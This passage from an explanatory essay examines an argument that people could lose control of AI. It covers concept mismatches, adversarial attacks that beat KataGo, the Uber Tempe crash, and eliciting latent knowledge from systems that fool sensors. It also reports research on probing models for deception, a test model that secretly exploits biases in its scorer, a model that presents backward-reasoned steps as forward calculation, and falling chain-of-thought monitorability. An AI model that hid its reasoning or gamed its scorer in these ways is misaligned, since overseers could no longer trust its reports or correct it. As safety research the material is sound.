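The term π(a | s) is the probability that a person with values R, who plans well but not perfectly, takes action a in situation s. Nobody can calculate it without a description of where each action leads, which the paper calls T. The standard method uses the true T and assumes that the person plans with it as well. But people simplify. They ignore details and treat some things as obstacles that are not. Rane and colleagues call such a simplified picture a construal, written T̃, and infer it together with the values:

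P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she will go to the fast-food restaurant even if she much prefers the bakery.

A simple numerical example shows what an observer would conclude using each method. Suppose the observer follows Alice on three trips. On the first, the bakery is on the open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard and she buys fast food. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when both places seem reachable to her, and always goes to the reachable one when only one does. The observer starts by treating all the possibilities as equally likely.

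| Alice prefers | Knows the buildings are unlocked | Probability of her three trips | Standard method | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 10% | 0.8% |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 90% | 7.4% |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | Not considered | 82.6% |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | Not considered | 9.2% |

The standard method gives a 90% probability that Alice prefers fast food, while the joint method gives an 83% probability that she prefers the bakery. More trips to courtyards would raise the standard method's probability for the wrong answer, since it treats each trip as further evidence that she prefers fast food.

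Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of three small mazes, where pale squares called notches represented unlocked buildings. A simulated walker who preferred a pink goal but ignored the notches reached it in only one of the three mazes. The standard method produced a confident but wrong inference that the walker preferred the yellow goal, while the joint method got the preference right. When the walkers understood notches, the two methods did about equally well.

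In this example, the machine has more accurate information than Alice about which doors open, but it mistakenly treats her as having the same information. Better knowledge of buildings would not correct this mistake, so this kind of error can persist even when a system becomes much more capable.

The researchers then gave the same task to 100 people. The participants watched replays of four walkers and said whether each one realised that notches were passable and whether each preferred the pink goal. They judged the preference correctly 98% or 99% of the time for three of the walkers. For the walker who preferred pink but ignored notches, 70% were right, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the other 30% made the standard method's mistake. Across the four walkers, people's judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and 0.76 with the standard method's. Four cases are very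 few for a correlation, and the instructions told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches.

The researchers also helped the joint method by including the right construal among the options, so the machine only had to choose it. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that a hard-coded list like theirs would clearly not be enough. Joint inference therefore corrects the error when somebody has already thought of the concept the person is using. One of their examples of where this matters is a driver who merges without seeing a car in the blind spot. A braking system should not infer that the driver wants to hit that car.

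They also give a ceiling on how much worse a system can do on the real task if it ignores construals:

gap ≤ γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D

Rmax is the largest reward at stake, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before it. D is the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between what an action really does and what the person thinks it does. Since D depends only on the worst mismatch, one door that Alice wrongly thinks is locked can raise the ceiling as much as a hundred such doors. The ceiling also rises steeply when the distant future counts for more. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the first part of the formula from 90 times Rmax to 9,900 times Rmax. The actual loss may be much smaller than the ceiling, but having only one mismatch doesn't guarantee a small loss.

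### Why leaving something out can be so costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective includes only some of the features of the world that a person cares about. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, optimising this objective eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, whichever features the objective includes.

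The conditions are fairly specific. The person must always prefer more of each feature, and the objective must rise with each feature it mentions. Resources must be limited, so that past some point more of one thing means less of another. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each extra unit of a feature adds less value than the last or takes more resources to produce. At least one feature that the objective omits must be able to fall very low. The system must also keep optimising the same objective until no further improvement is possible.

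Their example is a service that recommends videos. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of what people watch and the well-being of the community. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the objective includes only those two. All four features compete for users' limited attention, so the model requires the squares of the four values to add up to no more than 100. The figures below use this rule, with a starting point chosen for simplicity and no feature allowed to fall below zero.

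| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first both totals rise, as the designer hoped. After that, the system's score keeps rising while the designer's total falls. The last step is the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the system's score while eliminating all remaining diversity and well-being. Anyone who observed only the early stage would have concluded that the objective was good.

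The damage in the table is modest because no feature can fall below zero. The theorem's conclusion applies when an omitted feature can fall much further. It also concerns features that are left out completely, and giving a feature too little weight can do far less harm. If the video service's objective included all four features but gave well-being half its proper weight, the system would settle at a total of 19.4, very close to the best possible 20. If the objective left well-being out, the total would be 17.3. People who worry about small mismatches therefore need to say whether the system undervalues something or does not count it at all.

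The theorem doesn't mention concepts either, but it applies to them when a system's closest equivalent to what people meant leaves something out. For example, the hospital software's concept of being well leaves out whether anyone is at home to help. The theorem would apply equally to an objective that a careless manager wrote for human workers, if they pursued it as relentlessly as the system would.

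Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the bad outcome. The first is for the system to leave every feature its objective doesn't mention unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because nobody has a full list of the features to protect. The second is for people to keep revising the objective so that it always includes the features that currently matter most. This guarantees improvement if the system does not waste resources, does not interfere with corrections, and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The theorem therefore supports the tool view where people can keep correcting the system, and the loss-of-control argument where they can't.

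### KataGo and the circular groups

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. It plays far better than any human, and it learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker trained against a fixed copy of KataGo and had access to the copy's response to any position, but not to its weights. The first attacker exploited a loophole in the scoring. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could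 still affect the result, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the corrected program, and it found a deeper weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A competent person would see the danger and save the group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture.

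Without look-ahead, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to the attacker. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 97% of the time. At 10 million positions per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, the attacker won 72%. Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

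KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of the program's practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. For one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against the attack. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

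| Version of the program | Positions examined per move | Games won by an attacker using rings |
|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% |
| After the first repair, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| After more of this training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Latest version tested, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
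| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers trained the attackers for different lengths of time, so small differences between the rows mean little. But none of the repairs made the program safe from a fresh attacker. In the nine-round experiment, each version of the program learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it had just faced, given enough look-ahead. The next attacker usually found another ring that worked, which differed in size, position or the stones inside it. To a person, these rings are much the same and no harder to defend against.

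Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not involve rings. In this attack, KataGo needlessly let its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from capturing one in return. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but it was less effective when KataGo examined more.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle's software had no concept of jaywalking, but that was only part of the cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes a longer chain of failures in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

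The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. Its software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between staying still and moving along the next lane |
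| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software's predictions depended on how it classified an object. It assigned most kinds of object a typical goal, so it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Objects classified as "other" were assigned no goal and treated as stationary. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use a pedestrian's movement to predict that she would cross the road, as long as it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. It therefore treated Herzberg as a series of new objects, although her past positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road.

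The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software was to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. By then it was too late for that, so the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

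A rough calculation suggests that the car could have stopped in time if the software had not lost so much of it. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. At 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The sensors detected Herzberg more than twice that long before the impact. The software could have avoided her without identifying what she was, as long as it predicted where she was going.

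The car also had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. In a later test under the same lighting, a police officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have covered in about ten seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

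The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. The company's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. Some months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It also switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the actions of Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

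Uber's drivers routinely met jaywalkers, and their training prepared them for people crossing away from crosswalks. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The people involved therefore had the relevant concept, but the engineers had failed to build it into the software. The Tempe crash shows how a rule about pedestrians can fail in a case its categories do not cover. It is a poor example of a machine inventing alien concepts, because people had designed some of the most harmful assumptions.

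### Ordinary bugs or foreign concepts

An engineer might reply that all of these are bugs. Programs have always failed in situations that nobody tested, and people don't attribute a payroll system's errors to a difference in concepts. On this view, developers should just find and correct each fault.

Whether a failure comes from an ordinary error or a difference in concepts affects what a correction achieves. If a programmer wrote "less than" where she meant "at most", changing it fixes every affected case. But if a system sorts cases differently from people, training it on a few of its mistakes may fix those and leave others that people would consider the same mistake. The best evidence of which kind of failure occurred is therefore whether such mistakes remain after a repair. It also helps to know whether independently built systems fail in the same way, and whether the failure persists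 when developers replace the part they suspect.

KataGo's passing error behaved like a bug, since one added rule stopped the attack completely, but its trouble with rings was harder to fix. Training on some rings left it vulnerable to others, even though a person who understands one understands them all. The attacker that had trained only against KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used the method to beat several other programs. KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups, but the vision transformer had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that only plays opponents that judge positions as it does may never need a better way of judging rings.

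They conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. The internal evidence is less clear. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete in one and had a gap in the other. The network's 26th layer responded quite differently to the two positions in a few specific places. Training against the attack changed the response in those same places in a similar way to breaking the ring. So the network does detect something about rings, and the fault may lie in what it infers from them. KataGo would still not share the human concept, since sharing a concept includes drawing the same main inferences. But this would not show that it has a coherent alien concept instead, and nobody has yet described one.

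The Tempe crash is a more mixed case. The software discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object, an ordinary design fault that Uber later corrected. The unstable classification looks more like a problem with concepts, because a person pushing a bicycle fell between the software's categories of pedestrian and bicycle. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. But passing a test based on the accident that prompted the repair is weak evidence that the conceptual problem is fixed. The Go experiments show that a program can learn to handle a case it once failed on and still fail on the next one.

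The pneumonia model's asthma rule was not a bug in this narrow sense either, since the training procedure correctly learned what the records contained. The engineer is right that such failures need no mysterious explanation, but the loss-of-control argument doesn't depend on one. Its second premise requires only that a system's categories differ from people's in unusual cases and that wrong decisions follow.

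A more damaging objection is that KataGo's weakness was very hard to find. Training the attacker that used rings took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo itself, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before, despite years of public use. Such a weakness might never matter where nobody is trying to make a system fail. The objection is stronger for a machine that sorts parcels than for software that defends a network or trades in a market, which has opponents with a reason to search for weaknesses. The expert's wins also show that once someone has found the trick, others can use it without any computing power.

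### What better systems have changed

Greater ability does reduce these failures. KataGo loses less often to the attack when it examines more positions. After the nine rounds of training, one new attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The obstacle is that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Their results also show that superhuman skill does not by itself make a program reliable.

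Large language models can learn human concepts from text, so they should make fewer of the wrong decisions that come from lacking those concepts. The hospital's software treated normal readings as being well because it had no closer concept to use. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by being well enough to go home, and could point out that a confused man who lives alone should stay. It could also suggest, without a researcher listing the possibility for it, that Alice had not noticed the unlocked door.

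Even so, a system can know a concept without acting on it. A video service's model trained only on revenue and engagement could predict perfectly how its choices affect people's well-being and still make choices that reduce it. A more capable system would also get further down the table, and faster, before anyone intervened, which makes it harder to meet the condition that people have time to react. For agents that exceed their instructions, it therefore matters both whether they understood what their principals meant and whether training made them act on it.

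## Why the people in charge may not see the difference

A hospital that realised its software was treating normal readings as good health could retrain it, or have a nurse check every discharge. The software's past decisions won't reveal the problem if every patient with normal readings so far has also been healthy. But staff could ask the system what information it has about a patient, or examine its internal numbers. The third premise of the loss-of-control argument is that supervisors may not see a mismatch like this. How far that premise holds depends on how well these two methods work.

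### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system goes through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. People rate the footage rather than the actions because most of the sequences are too complicated for them to follow.

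Suppose one sequence keeps a thief out, while another lets him take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage is the same, so people rate the two equally. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must have represented the trick in some form. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, which is information that a system uses but people can't see in its output. More cameras would help, but a search that finds a way to fool one might also find a way to fool several.

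The natural remedy is to add a second component, a reporter, that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it keeps answering correctly in cases that people can't judge.

Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor's numbers imply about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For example, the predictor may have no category for the diamond's location, only a record of what occupies each point in space. The translator would search this record for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that.

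| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label: is the diamond there? | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens and takes it | Crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief feeds the camera a perfect recording and takes it | Diamond | None, because people can't tell | No | Yes |

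The first three rows are the training examples. Both reporters match every label, so the error is zero for each and training does not favor the translator. The reporters differ only on the fourth row, and developers can't train on it because they don't know the right label.

Mistakes in the labels make things worse, because training then favours the simulator, which reports what people believe. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and the thief fools them in ten. The translator's answers differ from the labels on those ten, so it scores 99%, while the simulator copies the mistakes and scores 100%.

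The simulator understands the question. It may know exactly what people mean by a diamond being in a room, and use that knowledge to predict their opinions. The concept mismatch makes the translator's job harder, because someone or something has to find which of the predictor's numbers correspond to "in the room". Christiano and colleagues call this problem ontology identification. They think a system that represents the world as atoms instead of objects is a useful example but an unlikely one. They are much more worried about a system whose internal categories are too messy for people to recognise as categories.

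### Remedies and the cases that defeat them

Christiano and colleagues tested remedies by argument. One person proposes a training method, and another tries to describe a possible predictor for which that method would produce a human simulator. A single plausible case is enough to reject the method, even if the case is unlikely. A method that fails this test might still work on most real systems. They chose such a strict test because they feared that methods that work on today's systems could fail soon after AI passes human ability, leaving little time to find new ones.

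The first group of remedies aims for better labels. A trusted person could operate the vault herself, try to fool other people, and label the results. She knows what she did, so her labels are correct even where a viewer would be mistaken. This would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick anyone could think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody knows.

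AI assistants could instead teach people the missing physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a system to predict something may take far less computing than turning the same knowledge into science that people can follow. In their most ambitious remedy, a computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would best predict the footage. People then adopt the new picture and use it to label the scenes. But the best picture for prediction may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could predict the footage very well but still couldn't tell whether the diamond was there.

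In the second group, developers keep the labels and add a training penalty for a feature they expect the simulator to have and the translator to lack.

| What developers penalise | Why this should favour the translator | How a simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | With a very large predictor, translation may be more complicated than a model of a person |
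| Computing time | A translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done | The human reasoning that the training questions require may be quick to simulate |
| Use of the predictor's later results | The theft comes before the footage that would fool people | It may be clear that people will be fooled before it is clear whether the thief will act |
| Working with many different predictors | A simulator needs little more than footage, which any predictor supplies | It could check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with all the others |
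| Inconsistent answers across similar scenes | A simulator's answer changes when a trick becomes invisible | It could simulate what would look consistent to people |

They found penalties on computing time and inconsistency the most promising, because the counterexamples to these need extra assumptions. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works in every case.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had published their report, held a contest for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, which went to ideas that survived all the objections on record at the time, though new objections followed. In one prize-winning idea, developers could penalise sudden switches in the answers. If a thief put up a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, it would eventually go up between two frames, where nobody could see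 it happen. The translator's answers would hardly change from one attempt to the next, while the simulator would suddenly switch from "stolen" to "safe". But developers would need a measure of how much the world had changed, and the predictor's internal numbers may not provide one. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, adding a "not" changes the numbers only slightly but the facts a great deal.

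*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves part of this argument. It defines an answer as honest if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. In one of its examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels whether pieces of code are correct. If the engineer's mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn, a fully capable system will reproduce them. If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some on harder code, the training may still produce a system that predicts her verdicts instead of reporting its own.

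The proof is narrower than the title suggests. It applies only to training that does not favor any one system over others that perform equally well on the training cases, and it shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. It does not cover methods that look inside a system. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so the problem exists even when concepts match. When concepts don't match, it is unclear what an honest answer would be, and they ask how a system could honestly answer a question about something that has no counterpart in its picture of the world.

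### What experiments have achieved

Researchers have had some success in detecting false statements from a model's internal numbers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. The researchers trained a probe on simple factual statements, then tested it on responses in which the model was playing a deceptive role. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 87% of the deceptive ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that such probes carry over reasonably well to new kinds of question after limited training, and calls them promising for eliciting latent knowledge.

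These tests have answers that people already know. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the difficulties of questions that people can't check. They tested two main approaches on Meta's older Llama 3.1 models. Easy-to-hard methods train a probe on simple questions and apply it to difficult ones. Unsupervised methods use no labels. They follow each statement with "yes" and then with "no", and look for a direction in the model's internal numbers along which the two versions get opposite scores. Truth has this property because if "yes" is right, "no" is wrong.

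Many other features can mislead the methods in this way. In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. In another test, the model had to judge whether statements from a fact-checking website were true. Nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy, so they had found a real distinction in the model other than the one people asked about.

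The researchers also tested whether the methods could tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. Supervisors will usually have many safe examples and few or no malicious ones, so some of the training sets were 99% or 100% safe. In those cases, only one method scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. That method, a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger, scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's better score gives some hope that elicitation becomes easier as models improve.

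When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the maths. They conclude that no method was reliable across their tests. They point out that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, because the people who need these methods have no correct answers to check the results against.

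*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had created a test model that exploits biases in the system that scored it and conceals that it does so. The biases are invented, so an outsider can't recognise the cheating from the model's answers alone. The researchers trained a second, honest persona into the model to review what it had just done. This persona identified the cheating with 96% accuracy, where Anthropic had reported accuracy near zero.

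This shows that training can get a model to reveal something it knows and conceals. It is weaker evidence about concepts humans don't share, because the test model had learned its biases from text that described them in English. The honest persona only had to disclose those biases, while the vault's reporter would also have to translate what it disclosed into human concepts.

### What a system says about its own reasoning

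Supervisors who can't read a system's internal numbers may rely on its explanations instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared the explanations given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with its internal computation. They traced which features, or recognisable patterns of activity, led to which others as the model produced an answer.

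When the model added 36 and 59, it ran two calculations at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked like a lookup table for last digits, in which 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

The explanation is a good account of how a person might add the numbers. The model learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people explain it, but it had to find its own way to do it. Ordinary training doesn't reward it for making its explanation match its method. So it gave the explanation a human simulator would give, which requires no intention to deceive. People also give inaccurate accounts of how they think, but a supervisor who relies on a colleague's account can at least assume that the colleague's mind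 works roughly like her own.

A wrong account of addition is harmless because anyone can check the sum. In another of the study's examples, the researchers gave the model a calculation it could not do internally, along with an answer the user claimed to have found. The model worked backwards from that answer to choose a number for the middle step, then presented the steps as if it had calculated forwards. A supervisor reading these steps would think they independently confirmed the user's answer.

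Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The tracing method makes some of these strategies readable, but it gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only part of what the model did.

Developers have also relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. It is better evidence than a later explanation because, on a difficult task, the model uses the written steps to reach its answer. A person or another model can read these steps for signs that the model is cheating or trying to get round a rule. Monitorability is how well such a reader can detect what the model is doing.

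In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its own evaluations had found a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. The decrease doesn't show that Astra conceals its reasoning or thinks in foreign concepts, because a model that can do more without writing it down would also be harder to monitor. Whatever the cause, supervisors have less evidence about how a more capable model reasons, and they can't assume that written reasoning will remain as informative as it has been.

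### Reading and teaching a machine's concepts

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's own concepts comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess without human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomasev and colleagues looked for chess concepts in the program's representations and taught them to grandmasters.

They started from positions in which AlphaZero strongly preferred one continuation to another. For each, they recorded the program's internal numbers along the line it chose, z⁺, and along a worse line, z⁻. They then searched for a list of weights v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

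v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

held throughout, where the dot is the same dot product that measures similarity in the odd-one-out test. Suppose the internal state has only three numbers. In one position the good line gives (3, 1, 2) and the bad line (1, 1, 2). In another, the good line gives (4, 0, 5) and the bad line (2, 0, 6). The weights (1, 0, 0) give 3 against 1 and 4 against 2, so the first number may stand for something that AlphaZero looks for in both positions. The third number doesn't work, because it is higher in the second bad line.

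Most directions found this way are of no use to a student, so the researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet choose the right moves, on examples of the concept and then testing it on examples it had not seen. They counted a concept as new if AlphaZero's own games captured it better than games between strong human players did.

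Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and attempted new ones. All four did better on the final set than on the first. Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from learning a concept and how much from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters were also given examples but no definitions, so the study doesn't establish that they could say what they had learned.

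Even so, the result counts against the idea that people can never follow a machine's concepts once these go beyond human ones. The study, however, discarded concepts that the earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn, so it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The students were also among the world's best players, and they could rely on AlphaZero to identify good moves. A nurse learning a diagnostic system's new category of patient would want to know whether the category was any good before relying on it.

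Another chess study suggests that some parts of a system will be harder to translate into human concepts than others. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. In its early layers, the researchers detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. The deeper layers might still contain these concepts in a form that is harder to extract. Either way, a supervisor who found familiar concepts in the early layers could easily overestimate how much of the network's decision she understood.

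Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, pictures what people can represent and what machines can represent as two overlapping circles. Most work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained systems, looks for human concepts in the machine, so it covers only what the two share. Kim concludes from results like these that people should also enlarge their own circle by learning some of the machine's concepts and inventing words for them. She and two colleagues later showed that a language model could learn invented words too, including one that controlled the length of its answers.

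Interpretability can be seen as translation between two languages, either of which can borrow concepts from the other. People have often borrowed concepts from their instruments. Doctors had no concept of blood pressure before they could measure it, and now they could hardly work without it. Borrowing from AI models is harder because they change so quickly. Medicine took decades to absorb the concept of blood pressure, while developers may replace a model within months, and its successor may not have the same concepts.

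### How much has to be translated

Supervisors could not do their job if they had to understand every concept a system uses, and they don't hold people to that standard. A hospital manager can supervise a surgeon without knowing how the surgeon recognises healthy tissue, as long as she can find out whether the patient survived and whether anyone falsified the notes.

Christiano and colleagues propose a similar limit, which they call narrow elicitation. The system has to answer only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer for anyone who knows the facts, and it needn't explain its new ideas. In their example, a chair looks the same as it did a minute ago, either because nobody has touched it or because somebody has swapped it for a copy. A system that represents the world as physical fields may have no concept of "the same chair", but it should still distinguish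 the two cases, because the chair looks the same for a different reason in each. Supervisors need to know whether the ordinary explanation for what they see is true.

They think this may be enough for safety even with very powerful systems. If an AI can keep people safe and leave them room to learn, people can settle the harder questions later. They also argue that borderline cases matter less than they seem to. Once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, and a supervisor doesn't need a precise definition of health to object. On this view, the translation has to cover only the concepts that bear on serious harm, and most of those are familiar.

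Narrow elicitation works well for the vault and for a car's brakes. It is less convincing for the hospital, where staff face borderline cases every day. There is no single clear answer to whether a confused man with normal readings is well enough to go home, so the method isn't guaranteed to produce a reliable one. Staff could still use it to learn that a drug had steadied his readings without treating his illness, which would help them a great deal.

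Supervisors also have to think of what to ask. The researchers who found the pneumonia model's rule about asthma weren't looking for it, but they noticed it because the model's rules were readable. They would have had little reason to check whether a less readable model treated asthma as good for patients. A list of questions about known harms is least useful against a harm nobody has imagined, so supervisors also need ways to notice that something is odd before they know what to ask.

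Gradual changes are harder still. Christiano and colleagues admit that people's values and judgment could go wrong in a vast number of ways without any single step looking wrong to them. A system could truthfully answer every question about the next day while its decisions slowly changed what people regarded as normal. If an agent does AI research, each change it makes to the next model might pass every question on the list, but its supervisors would still need a way to judge where the changes were leading.

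## How control passes from people to the systems they rely on

A supervisor who overlooks a mismatch in concepts can still correct the problem if she notices the harm and can step in. The fourth premise of the loss-of-control argument is that people gradually lose the ability to step in, because their reliance on a system grows and is hard to reverse. Whether this is true depends on what control requires and on how much of it people give up when they delegate.

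### What control requires

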